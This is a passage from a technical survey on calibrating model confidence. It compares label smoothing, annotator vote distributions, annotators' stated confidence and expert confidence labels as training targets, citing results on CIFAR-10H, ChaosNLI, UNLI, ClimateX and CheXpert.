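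The improvement probably comes from the penalty restraining the logits during training, an effect that carries over to new questions. The models are unlikely to have simply learned to be 10% less sure of their answers, because smoothing spreads that 10% over the whole vocabulary. With 256,000 tokens, each wrong token gets a target of about 0.0000004. A model that matched this target would give the right token over two million times the probability of any single wrong one. If an evaluator then compared only the tokens for four answer options, the model would look almost completely certain.

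### Facts the model already knew

The choice of fine-tuning data can cause overconfidence. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, sorted the questions of a science quiz by whether Llama3-8B could already answer them. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of known questions. Calibration generally worsened as that share rose, starting when known questions made up only a fifth of the data. Accuracy and confidence rose together on unknown questions, but on known questions accuracy levelled off after about 200 training steps while confidence kept rising.

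Removing a quarter of the known questions improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another. Wang and colleagues instead kept all the questions and added a smoothing term only for those on which the model's loss was already low. On the science quiz, this reduced the ECE from 0.112 to 0.025, compared with 0.099 for temperature scaling. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.6%, but it fell when they applied the smoothing term to every question or to a random set the same size as the low-loss group.

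This method varies the doubt from example to example, but the amount still doesn't depend on the evidence for a claim. It adds the most doubt to the facts that the model has learned best. *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) describes earlier schemes that differ in where they smooth most. One smooths most where the model's output is concentrated on a single answer, to reduce that concentration. Another smooths most near the boundary between classes, where even the best possible classifier would often be wrong. Only the second resembles a curator's credence. Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026), in *FedLAS*, object that ordinary smoothing addresses only overconfidence, and they use the size of a network's internal features to also detect examples on which the model is underconfident.

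### Damage to the ranking of answers

Many users need only a ranking of a model's predictions by confidence. A hospital might accept the diagnoses a classifier is most confident in and send the rest to a doctor, which is called selective classification. The share of cases the hospital accepts is the coverage, and the error rate among them is the risk. Any change to the probabilities that preserves their order leaves both unchanged.

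Label smoothing harms a network's ranking of its predictions by confidence, although in theory it should preserve their order, for example by turning true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 into 0.68 and 0.86. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found this harm in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, where they trained networks from scratch and varied only the smoothing. To keep the error rate on ImageNet to 1%, every smoothed network had to decline to classify nearly all the images.

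They also mixed ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same kinds of object, which the networks had not trained on, and accepted the 10% of pictures with the highest confidence. These are the results for one network design, with 9,088 accepted pictures in each row:

| ε | Wrong photographs | Wrong sketches | Error rate among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
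| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |

Smoothing lowered the error rate over all the pictures combined. The extra mistakes were concentrated where the network was most confident, and most were on sketches. The pattern was weaker in a second network design.

*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support. Smoothing reduced accuracy, averaged over all levels of coverage, from 0.927 to 0.905 on ImageNet and from 0.993 to 0.979 on small photographs in ten classes. But it helped slightly with another use of uncertainty, choosing which examples people should label next.

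### The gradient argument and a remedy

Xia and colleagues trace the damage to the extra term in the loss, ε × (z_y − z̄). Consider its effect on the largest logit, which belongs to the answer the model prefers. If that answer matches the label, the slope of the term is ε − ε/K, and training pushes the logit down. If the label names another answer, the slope is −ε/K, and training pushes the logit slightly up. Averaged over many similar inputs, the downward push is

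ε × (1 − chance of error) − ε/K

The last part raises all the logits equally, so it doesn't change the probabilities. The remaining effect is strongest for the predictions most likely to be right.

With five classes and ε = 0.1, a half-trained model might give 90% confidence to two groups of pictures but be right 95% of the time on one group and 50% on the other. Smoothing's downward push on confidence is 0.075 for the reliable group and 0.03 for the unreliable one, so it reduces confidence more where that confidence was better justified. A model that fitted all its data perfectly would not have this problem, because equal confidence would then mean an equal chance of error, but real models fit some kinds of input much better than others.

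The argument describes how training pushes a network, not where the network ends up, but Xia and colleagues found the predicted pattern in new data. Among predictions with the same probability, smoothed networks had larger top logits when wrong than when right. Networks trained on hard labels showed little difference.

Their remedy, logit normalisation, uses this trace. It comes from earlier work by Cattelan and Silva and requires no retraining. The user ranks predictions by the largest logit divided by the overall size of the logit vector:

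score = largest logit / (Σ |logit|^p)^(1/p)

The power p is a whole number from 1 to 8, chosen on held-out data. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but, for positive logits, lowers this score. For example, the logits (4, 2) and (6, 4) both give the first answer a probability of 88%. With p = 2, their scores are 0.89 and 0.83, so the prediction with the larger logits ranks lower. In a smoothed network, that prediction is more likely to be wrong.

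Normalisation restored most of the ranking ability that smoothed networks had lost. It made little difference to networks trained on hard labels, whose top logits don't carry that extra information. The normalised score is not a probability, so a user who wants one would still have to convert the score using held-out outcomes.

It is less clear how far instruction-tuned language models share the problem. Xia and colleagues found it in a small text classifier that judged film reviews, though with much heavier smoothing (ε = 0.6). The two studies of instruction tuning measured accuracy and calibration error, which can both stay the same or improve while the ranking gets worse.

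## Targets built from disagreement among annotators

Label smoothing lowers the confidence of every label by the same amount, but targets built from disagreement among annotators can vary that amount by example. Curators who choose labels by majority vote have already collected the votes needed to compute these targets.

### Turning votes into a target

The most direct target is the vote share, the fraction of annotators who chose each label. Some researchers instead apply softmax to the vote counts, exponentiating each count and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) does this for hate speech datasets with at most five annotators per item. Three votes for "hate" and two for "not hate" become 0.731 and 0.269, compared with vote shares of 0.6 and 0.4.

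A third approach, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, assumes that each item has one correct label that nobody has observed. It estimates how reliable each annotator is and calculates how likely each answer is to be correct. The table compares the three approaches for a question with two answers. The last row assumes that each annotator is independently right 70% of the time and that both answers are equally likely before any annotations are seen.

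| Method | 3 votes of 5 | 7 votes of 10 | 70 votes of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Softmax of the counts | 0.73 | 0.98 | over 0.999 |
| One hidden correct label | 0.70 | 0.97 | over 0.999 |

The softmax depends only on the gap between the vote counts, so a large panel makes it extreme even when opinion is divided. The hidden-label estimate also becomes extreme, but with better reason, because 70 votes against 30 are overwhelming evidence for the majority answer if there is one correct answer and people err independently. The vote share requires neither assumption and describes only how the annotators voted.

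In *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization*, Wright and Augenstein (2022) tested these methods on four language tasks and found that none was consistently best. Softmax worked well on two tasks with fewer than 1,000 training examples and much worse on detecting toxic comments, while methods that assume a hidden correct label showed the opposite pattern. Combining the targets from all the methods gave the most consistent results.

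The usual training loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the vote distribution h and the model's probabilities p:

KL = Σ h log(h/p)

It differs from cross-entropy only by the entropy of the votes, so it teaches a model the same probabilities.

### Photographs with fifty votes each

Much of the later work builds on CIFAR-10H, a set of vote distributions that Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected for small photographs in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). They start from a classifier's expected loss on future labels. For each photograph, this is the average loss over all possible answers, weighted by each answer's probability. Majority labels give the right weights only if every other answer has zero probability. Peterson and colleagues therefore use vote shares as the weights, because they assume that people's choices approximate the true probabilities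 better than a single label does.

The photographs are the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes such as "cat", "deer" and "truck". They measure only 32 by 32 pixels, which makes some of them hard to recognise. The final dataset has 511,400 judgments, about 51 per photograph, from 2,571 people. About every twentieth trial showed an obvious image as a check, and the researchers excluded 14 people who failed too many.

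Researchers trained eight network designs from scratch on the annotators' vote shares and, separately, on the official hard labels. Compared with hard labels, vote shares raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 photographs. On a set of less familiar animals and objects, such as zebras, which counted as horses, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. Log loss fell from 0.7 to 0.5 on the first set and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the second. Training on vote shares made the networks much less confident when they were wrong but only slightly less confident when they were right.

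A second experiment asked which property of the targets mattered. The researchers first trained each network on the 50,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 training images and then fine-tuned it with different targets. These are the log losses for one design, Wide ResNet:

| Fine-tuning targets | Against human votes | Against official labels | On newly collected photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official hard labels | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
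| Blends of two photographs and their labels | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Average votes for the whole class | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Votes for each photograph | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Hard labels drawn at random from the votes | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

The network learned more about human uncertainty from the votes for each photograph than from the class averages, so some of the useful information was specific to the image. Hard labels resampled from the votes at each pass worked about as well as the vote shares. This agrees with the earlier result that a model learns the average of its targets.

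On held-out CIFAR-10 photographs, scored against the official labels, networks trained on the vote shares had a worse log loss than those trained on hard labels in seven of the eight designs and the same loss in the eighth. On the newly collected photographs, they did better in all eight. One explanation is that individual people make more mistakes on these tiny pictures than the fine-tuned networks do, so their votes contain too much doubt for the held-out photographs. The networks make more mistakes on the new photographs, so the extra doubt would be appropriate there.

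### Human votes against free smoothing

Those experiments did not compare the annotators' votes with ordinary label smoothing at a range of strengths. If some smoothing strength ε worked as well as the votes, nobody would need to pay fifty annotators. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) reports this comparison on the ChaosNLI dataset.

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 new judgments for each item. In natural language inference, annotators read a context and decide whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Kohli used 3,113 items that Nie and colleagues had selected from two older datasets because only three of the five original annotators agreed. With 100 annotators, the majority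 answer changed on 25% of the items from one dataset and 32% from the other. For example, three of the original five had inferred that a woman wearing headphones was listening to music, but 93 of the new 100 chose "neither".

Kohli fine-tuned a language classifier on 2,179 items and tested it on 467 others, using the majority label, the majority label with five strengths of smoothing, or the full vote distribution. The results are averages over five runs:

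| Training targets | Accuracy | ECE | KL divergence from the votes | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard majority labels | 76.9% | 0.036 | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Smoothed, ε = 0.05 | 76.5% | 0.047 | 0.199 | 0.489 |
| Smoothed, ε = 0.1 | 76.2% | 0.049 | 0.182 | 0.487 |
| Smoothed, ε = 0.2 | 76.4% | 0.077 | 0.175 | 0.483 |
| Smoothed, ε = 0.3 | 77.4% | 0.099 | 0.177 | 0.460 |
| Smoothed, ε = 0.5 | 77.5% | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.446 |
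| Votes of 100 annotators | 77.8% | 0.098 | 0.136 | 0.643 |

Entropy correlation compares the spread of the model's probabilities with the spread of the votes, item by item. It is high when the model's probabilities are most spread out on the items that most divide people. No amount of smoothing improved it noticeably over hard labels, because every smoothed target has the same entropy, however much people disagree about the item. Training on the votes raised it to 0.643 and lowered the KL divergence to 0.136, compared with 0.175 for the best smoothing. Two separate groups of 100 annotators differ by a KL divergence of only about 0.04, according to Nie and colleagues, so the model still has room to improve. The small differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

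Hard labels had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than soft labels, 0.036 against 0.098, because this ECE counts the majority answer as correct. A model that gives 62% to an answer that 62% of annotators chose therefore looks underconfident.

Smoothing can match training on the votes for some items only by doing worse on others. Kohli divided the test items into thirds by how much the annotators disagreed. On the most disputed third, smoothing with ε = 0.5 had a lower KL divergence than training on the votes, 0.143 against 0.167. On the clearest third it did far worse, at 0.265 against 0.121.

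Splitting the Brier score into its three parts, with the annotators' votes as the reference, gives the same result. Label smoothing with ε = 0.3 cut miscalibration from 0.033 to 0.012 but barely changed resolution, which went from 0.160 to 0.161. Training on the votes cut miscalibration to 0.005 and raised resolution to 0.171.

A model trained on votes could do well simply because the same annotators judge it, so Kohli trained models on the votes of 80 annotators and tested them against the other 20. The entropy correlation was 0.577 for vote targets and at most 0.417 for smoothing. With a larger classifier, it was 0.615 for vote targets and at most 0.366 for smoothing. The advantage therefore does not depend on particular annotators or one network, although both groups of annotators came from the same population.

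### How many annotators are enough

One hundred judgments per item is far more than most projects can afford. Kohli drew smaller panels at random from the 100 annotators and measured how much of the improvement over hard labels remained:

| Annotators per item | Share of the KL improvement | Share of the correlation improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
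| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

About ten annotators are enough to match the vote distribution closely, but learning which items divide people takes 20 to 50. KL divergence, which measures the match, depends mostly on the probability of the leading answer, and a small panel estimates that fairly well. Entropy, which measures disagreement, also depends on the less popular answers. With three annotators and three possible answers, the votes can only be unanimous, split two to one or split three ways, so entropy can take only three values. The entropy of three annotators' votes correlates at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100 annotators' votes, compared with 0.85 for a panel of 20.

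Adding a fraction of an imaginary vote to every answer makes small panels more useful, because an answer that nobody happened to choose no longer gets a target of zero. In one series of runs with ten annotators, adding a third of a vote to each of the three answers reduced the KL divergence from 0.150 to 0.137, almost the same as the 0.136 from 100 annotators. The entropy correlation was still lower than with 100 annotators, at 0.617 compared with 0.640.

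Kohli found a similar pattern in ratings of whether conversations were safe, where three annotators gave 90% of the KL improvement but only 62% of the correlation improvement. The exact numbers may not carry over to other tasks. The experiments also kept the set of items fixed, so they don't show whether spending the same budget on labelling more items would help more. The procedure for choosing when to stop training always used all 100 votes per item, which a project with ten annotators would not have.

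Khurana and colleagues' experiment is closer to ordinary practice. They trained a classifier on 41,832 possible examples of hate speech, each labeled by one to five annotators. Soft targets improved calibration slightly, but the classifier remained highly confident on many items the annotators disagreed on.

### Soft targets or corrected labels

A new round of annotation reveals disagreement and can also correct the original labels. If a photograph of a dog is labeled "cat" in a dataset and 45 of 50 new annotators choose "dog", the new target helps a model mainly by correcting the answer. A comparison between old hard labels and new vote shares can't separate the benefit of these corrections from the benefit of soft labels.

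Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the effect of changing the favoured answer from the effect of softening the label. They did this by adding a third set of targets, which used the majority answer from the new annotation as a hard label. The old and new hard labels differ only in which answer they favour, while the new hard label and the soft target favour the same answer and differ only in softness.

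Researchers recruited 480 people to label images of digits, with about six annotators per image. They deliberately included many difficult images, taking some from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the rest from a synthetic set that another model had generated to be ambiguous. For each digit from 0 to 9, annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure". In one version of the soft targets, "yes" counts as 1 and "unsure" as 0.5, and each annotator's weights are then rescaled to sum to one. Someone who answers "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9 contributes 0.67 to 4 and 0.33 to 9. The target for an image is the average over its annotators.

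On the MNIST images that divided annotators, accuracy was about three percentage points higher when measured against the new majority labels, whichever targets the networks had trained on. Pavlovic and colleagues attribute this part of the gain to corrected labels. Training on soft targets instead of the new hard labels added another one to four points on these images and one to two points on the unanimous ones. Many of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

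Earlier studies may therefore have credited soft targets with gains that came from correcting labels. But the three points come mainly from correcting the test labels, and Peterson and colleagues used the same official test labels for both kinds of training. Only corrections to the training labels could have inflated their gain of one to two points. On MNIST, training on the new hard labels instead of the old ones made little difference to accuracy. On the synthetic digits, where a third of the favoured answers changed, it mattered much more. These are the results there for LeNet, the most capable of three small networks, with the new majority answers as the reference:

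| Training targets | Accuracy, unanimous images | Accuracy, disputed images | KL divergence, disputed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original synthetic targets | 77.7% | 56.3% | 1.612 |
| New majority as a hard label | 92.5% | 60.7% | 0.905 |
| Soft targets | 96.5% | 65.1% | 0.479 |

The remaining benefit was clearest in the probabilities. On disputed MNIST images, LeNet's KL divergence from the human targets fell from 2.214 with the original labels to 1.661 with the corrected ones and 0.669 with soft targets. About a third of the improvement came from correcting the labels and two-thirds from softening them. On unanimous images the three kinds of target did about equally well, as expected when there is little disagreement to learn.

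Soft targets also made the networks' confidence more consistent between runs. On disputed synthetic digits, average confidence varied by about 0.03 with hard majority labels and 0.005 with soft targets. A soft target specifies how confident the network should be, whereas with a hard label that can depend on the network's random starting point. These benefits appeared with only six annotators per image, although each gave a more detailed answer than a single vote. The networks were small and the pictures simple, so the size of the effect in large models is unknown.

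### What a vote share measures

These experiments show that models can learn human disagreement. Whether anyone should adopt the resulting probability as a credence depends on what the votes measure. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) defines the target as the probability that a human annotator gives an item a particular label. This definition doesn't require the label to be true.

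The share of annotators who choose a label can match the probability that the label is correct. Suppose annotators split 70 to 30 on each of a thousand blurred photographs, and the majority is right on 700 of them. A target of 0.7 is then calibrated. But if the annotators err independently, the majority will be right far more than 70% of the time, and the target will be too low. The target may be too high if a misleading shadow fools many of them in the same way, because the majority may then be right less often.

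Vague wording causes another kind of disagreement. In one ChaosNLI item, annotators read a description of a person gliding with a huge parachute and judged whether the person "is falling to safety with the parachute". Fifty said that this was definitely correct, and fifty said that it was neither correct nor incorrect. They split over what "falling to safety" implies, and there may be no fact that makes either half wrong. A model that assigns 50% to each label describes the sentence's ambiguity accurately.

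People can also disagree about whether something is polite or offensive because their values or experiences differ, so the vote share depends on who votes. In Wright and Augenstein's experiment on toxic comments, the training labels came from annotators who identified as African American or LGBTQ, and the test labels came from a different, unselected pool. Classifiers trained on the first group's majority votes scored almost 20 points lower on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100, than classifiers trained on the unselected pool's labels. A target of 0.7 for "toxic" should therefore come with the population it describes, because another group might give 0.4 without either group being wrong.

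### The vote as ground truth, and shared misconceptions

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that for ambiguous data "the annotation distribution itself is the ground truth". On this view, a majority label misstates the facts about an ambiguous item, and a model that copies the votes is right, not merely cautious. (They call this uncertainty epistemic, though ambiguity in an item is usually classed as aleatoric.)

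In one paper, small classifiers trained on vote distributions had lower KL divergence than those trained on majority labels, by 13% on ChaosNLI, 16% on politeness ratings and 32% on the harder photographs from CIFAR-10H. The paper gives 32% as the average reduction, but these three figures average about 20%. Entropy correlation rose on all three datasets, for example from 0.130 to 0.284 on ChaosNLI. Accuracy improved on ChaosNLI and stayed about the same on the other two.

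These results show that the method reproduces the annotators' votes, but not that the votes are correct, because the votes are also the standard for success. This hardly matters for the parachute sentence, but it matters a great deal for a factual claim such as "the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon with the naked eye", which is false. If 90 of 100 annotators believe the claim, the target is 0.9, and a model that learns it has a KL divergence of zero from the votes. Measured against the truth, the model's Brier score on the claim is 0.81, only a little better than the score of 1 that a hard majority label would produce.

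Going from 100 annotators to 10,000 would shrink the standard error of the vote share from three percentage points to 0.3, but this would only give a more precise estimate of how common the misconception is. Testing the model on annotators it hadn't learned from, as Kohli did, would confirm the 0.9, since the new annotators would share the belief. The Dawid–Skene approach would do worse, because it would treat such a large majority as near-proof that the claim is true. If all 100 annotators were wrong, the soft target would be identical to a hard label.

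Screening annotators by their agreement with a consensus can remove people who know better than the majority. Nie and colleagues tested their annotators during the work with items on which more than 95% of an earlier group had agreed. They showed the consensus answer as a correction to anyone who gave a different one, and blocked annotators whose accuracy on these items fell below 75%. This is a sensible way to catch carelessness when the task is to report how people understand a sentence. If a curator screened annotators of factual claims in the same way, they could be penalised for correct answers wherever a misconception was common enough.

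Singh and colleagues limit their argument to data with genuine ambiguity, so a factual misconception does not refute it. The limit is hard to apply because a vote share doesn't distinguish vague wording from ignorance. Singh and colleagues suggest that persistent disagreement among experts often indicates real ambiguity, but most of the votes in these datasets come from crowd workers, who typically spent 10 to 13 seconds on each ChaosNLI item. A curator could ask whether the annotators would still disagree after looking up the answer. In the Great Wall example they probably would not, and in that case the right target is the answer they would find.

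## Confidence stated by annotators, and datasets that record it

Vote shares can hide doubt that every annotator has. Suppose each annotator is 51% sure that a blurred photograph shows a truck and 49% sure it shows a car. They all vote "truck", so the target for "truck" becomes 1. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, use a case like this to argue that curators should ask each annotator for probabilities.

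### Formats for recording doubt

The most direct format is a percentage, which the annotator types in or sets on a slider. For a true-or-false claim, one percentage determines the whole training target, but the curator has to know whether it refers to the claim or to the annotator's answer. An annotator who answers "false" with 90% confidence gives the claim a 10% chance of being true, so storing 90% as the target for "true" would reverse their judgment.

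Giving a percentage for each of ten possible answers is a lot of work, so a curator may ask annotators only for percentages on the two most likely answers and a list of those they rule out. Pavlovic and colleagues used a "yes", "no" and "unsure" format for digits, which doesn't require annotators to state their confidence as a number.

Experts often express doubt in words, such as "high confidence" or "possible", so a curator who wants a number has to assign one. One way is to ask readers how much confidence the words convey. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five crowd workers scored each hedged phrase from 0 to 100. The researchers then filtered the scores by their distance from the average for each intended level of confidence, which left 12,762 of 50,000. Filtering like this makes the wording look more precise than it is. In *Internal, Verbalised,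 and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), annotators gave a lower and an upper bound for hedged answers, and some ranges for the same answer did not overlap, even among annotators who passed the attention checks.

### From an answer to a target

Collins and colleagues collected labels for some of the CIFAR-10H photographs. In their example, an annotator answers "truck, 70%" and "automobile, 20%", which leaves 10% unassigned. If the annotator also rules out the six animal classes, only airplane and ship remain, and the main method splits the 10% evenly between them. The table compares this method with other conversions they tried.

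| Information used | Truck | Automobile | Airplane and ship, each | Animals, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both percentages and the exclusions | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Both percentages | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| First percentage and the exclusions | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| First percentage | 0.70 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| The two choices without percentages | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

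In the first row, the annotator supplied the 0.70, the 0.20 and the zeros for the animals. The curator assumed the even split between airplane and ship, and the annotator might think a ship is much more likely.

The method adjusts annotators' answers in two further ways. Percentages need not sum to 100, so it rescales them, turning 90% and 60% into 0.6 and 0.4. If an annotator assigns the full 100% to the named answers but leaves some other classes unticked, the method moves roughly a tenth of the probability to those classes. This assumes the annotator still considers them possible, though the person may not have bothered to tick every box. Collins and colleagues chose the value of 0.1 based on the networks' results on held-out data, not on what annotators believed.

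The instructions also affect what a stated confidence means. Collins and colleagues asked annotators to consider how 100 other crowd workers might respond, so a stated 70% could be the annotator's own confidence in a label, a prediction of the share of workers who would choose it, or a mixture of the two.

### Six annotators against fifty-one

CIFAR-10S, a dataset by Collins and colleagues, contains 6,200 soft labels from 248 participants for 1,000 images, or about six per image. Most of the images had particularly divided the CIFAR-10H annotators.

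They trained three network designs on 7,000 images, giving soft targets to 900 and the official hard labels to the rest. They then tested the networks on 3,000 other images, with the CIFAR-10H votes as the reference:

| Targets for the 900 images | Cross-entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Official hard labels | 2.026 | 0.277 |
| Equal probability for every class | 1.599 | 0.203 |
| Votes of about 51 annotators (CIFAR-10H) | 1.325 | 0.201 |
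| Stated confidence of about six annotators (CIFAR-10S) | 1.369 | 0.203 |

The stated confidence of six annotators worked about as well as the votes of 51. Both kinds of human label had an advantage in cross-entropy, but the calibration error is weak evidence for either, because targets with no information about the image did equally well on it.

Results improved slightly when each training step used one randomly chosen annotator's answer instead of the average. Cross-entropy was then 1.281 with CIFAR-10S and 1.293 with CIFAR-10H. Ordinary label smoothing had a worse cross-entropy (1.368) but a better calibration error than CIFAR-10S (0.175 against 0.184).

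Using fewer people did not save time. Each detailed answer took a median of 32 seconds per image, compared with 1.8 seconds for a single vote, so six detailed answers take 192 seconds and 51 votes take about 92. The percentages may not improve the results enough to justify the time they add. When Collins and colleagues kept each annotator's two choices but split the probability evenly between them, cross-entropy rose only from 1.287 to 1.300, well within the margin of error. They estimate that this simpler format would halve the time per image, from 154 to 77 seconds, but still conclude that the percentages provide a useful signal.

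Asking for detailed answers makes more sense when annotators are scarce, as in many medical specialties. With one annotator per image, replacing votes with stated confidence cut the networks' loss on deliberately distorted images from 19.2 to 12.6. The answers were fairly stable. When participants saw an image again, about 7% changed their first choice, and the others changed its probability by an average of 6%.

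### Probabilities for sentences

*Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) presents UNLI, a dataset of 61,597 pairs of a premise and a hypothesis. Two or three crowd workers estimated how likely each hypothesis was to be true given its premise, and the dataset records the average of their estimates. For the premise "A man is singing into a microphone", the average was 95% for "A man performs a song", 84% for performing on stage, 14% for performing in a bar and 0.6% for singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium. The older dataset that supplied the pairs labels all four "neutral".

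Annotators used a slider with 10,000 steps, and a formula turned its position x into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − 5000)))

This stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where people are most sensitive to small differences. Chen and colleagues chose the constant β by tuning it in pilot studies, and used different values for the two halves of the slider. The choice greatly affects low probabilities. A slider a quarter of the way along would give 0.7% with β = 0.002 and 0.06% with β = 0.003. One target in the dataset puts the chance that a race car sitting in the pits is going fast at about one in 3.5 million, which is more precise than two or three people's judgments can support.

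Chen and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on 55,517 of these probabilities. Its predictions on other pairs correlated with the human averages at 0.638. They also trained a model on about 500,000 pairs with the older categorical labels, replacing each label with the average probability for its category. That model had nine times as much data but reached only 0.520. New human judgments correlated with the original averages at 0.698 and differed from them by about 28 percentage points (root mean square), so the targets are noisy.

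Later evidence on UNLI's usefulness is mixed. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) argues that some of UNLI's numbers fit poorly with the votes in the older dataset, and cites three studies in which fine-tuning on UNLI appeared to hurt performance on other tasks. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reuses UNLI's numbers to test whether models can match words that express probability to percentages.

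Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, trained larger models on UNLI and added targets that came from other language models rather than people. Four open models estimated probabilities for pairs from two hard-labelled datasets, and the researchers kept the estimates when they were close. When the estimates diverged, another language model rated the reasoning behind each one, and the researchers gave more weight to those with better ratings.

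Their training target is a distribution over ranges of probability. With ten ranges, a human answer of 70% becomes a bell curve centred on 0.7. If its standard deviation is 0.05, the ranges 60–70% and 70–80% each get a target of about 0.48, and the ranges on either side of those get about 0.02 each. The researchers tuned this spread for performance, so it doesn't measure how unsure anyone was about the 70%.

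On UNLI, their 14-billion-parameter model had a rank correlation of 0.813 with the human averages, compared with 0.707 for an earlier fine-tuned model and 0.727 for people. The model could beat people because the task is to predict a panel's average answer, whether or not the panel's odds are right. Adding the model-made targets didn't improve this result, but it improved results on 11 of the 14 tests.

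### Official confidence in climate statements

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, attaches labels such as "high confidence" to individual findings in its reports. In *ClimateX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) used a text search to extract 8,094 sentences that end with such a label. Each label expresses a team of scientists' confidence in the claim itself.

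The IPCC's confidence labels are not probabilities. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) bases confidence on the evidence and how far it agrees, and warns that it "should not be interpreted probabilistically". Probabilities have a separate scale, on which "likely" means at least 66%. Earlier IPCC guidance (2005) defined "high" confidence as about 8 chances in 10 of being correct, "medium" as about 5 and "low" as about 2. Entering 0.8 for "high confidence" in a later report would apply a rule that its scientists were not using. Lacombe and colleagues score the four levels from 0 to 3, which treats every step as equal. On the 2005 scale, the step from "medium" to "high" is 30 percentage points, but the step from "high" to "very high" can be as small as 10.

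ClimateX is also a selective sample of climate science. The 2010 guidance lets authors state overwhelmingly supported findings as plain facts, and the text search misses those findings. The guidance also tells authors to reserve "low" and "very low" confidence for areas of major concern, and ClimateX has no "very low" statements.

Researchers have mostly used ClimateX to test models, but Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) also trained one on it in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on 7,794 statements, using the confidence levels as hard labels. It predicted the correct level for 53.7% of 300 other statements. The best of the much larger models they tested without web search scored 48.7%, and three non-experts scored 36.2%.

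With web search, the best large model reached 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues attribute this to its access to evidence, but the model may also have found the labelled sentences, which are online. Either way, the score measures agreement with the scientists' judgment at the time, which Lacombe and colleagues call "a moving target".

Other bodies publish similar ratings. Lacombe and colleagues added 1,053 ratings from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which sorts substances and exposures into groups from "carcinogenic" to "probably not carcinogenic". *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) uses claims from the US National Climate Assessment. The assessment's authors also explain each confidence level in writing. Such explanations would help a curator decide whether new evidence should change a rating.

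### X-ray reports marked "uncertain"

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) contains 224,316 chest X-rays. A program with hand-written rules labelled them from the radiologists' written reports, marking each of 14 observations as positive, negative or uncertain. "Uncertain" covers both a radiologist's doubt ("may represent mild interstitial pulmonary edema") and vague wording ("heart size is stable"). For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, more labels are uncertain (12.8%) than positive (6.8%).

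Irvin and colleagues trained networks with five treatments of the uncertain labels and checked them against a panel of three radiologists on 200 studies. The scores below are for consolidation and for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. They give the chance that the network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one:

| Treatment of "uncertain" | Atelectasis | Consolidation |
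|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.818 | 0.938 |
| Negative (0) | 0.811 | 0.932 |
| Positive (1) | 0.858 | 0.899 |
| Replaced by another network's prediction | 0.833 | 0.939 |
| Treated as a third class | 0.821 | 0.937 |

Treating uncertain cases as positive was the best approach for atelectasis and the worst for consolidation, although only the atelectasis difference was statistically significant. Irvin and colleagues suggest this is because radiologists often write "atelectasis versus consolidation", which makes both labels uncertain, but the panel often decided that such patients had atelectasis and not consolidation. The uncertain label therefore meant a high probability of atelectasis but a low probability of consolidation.

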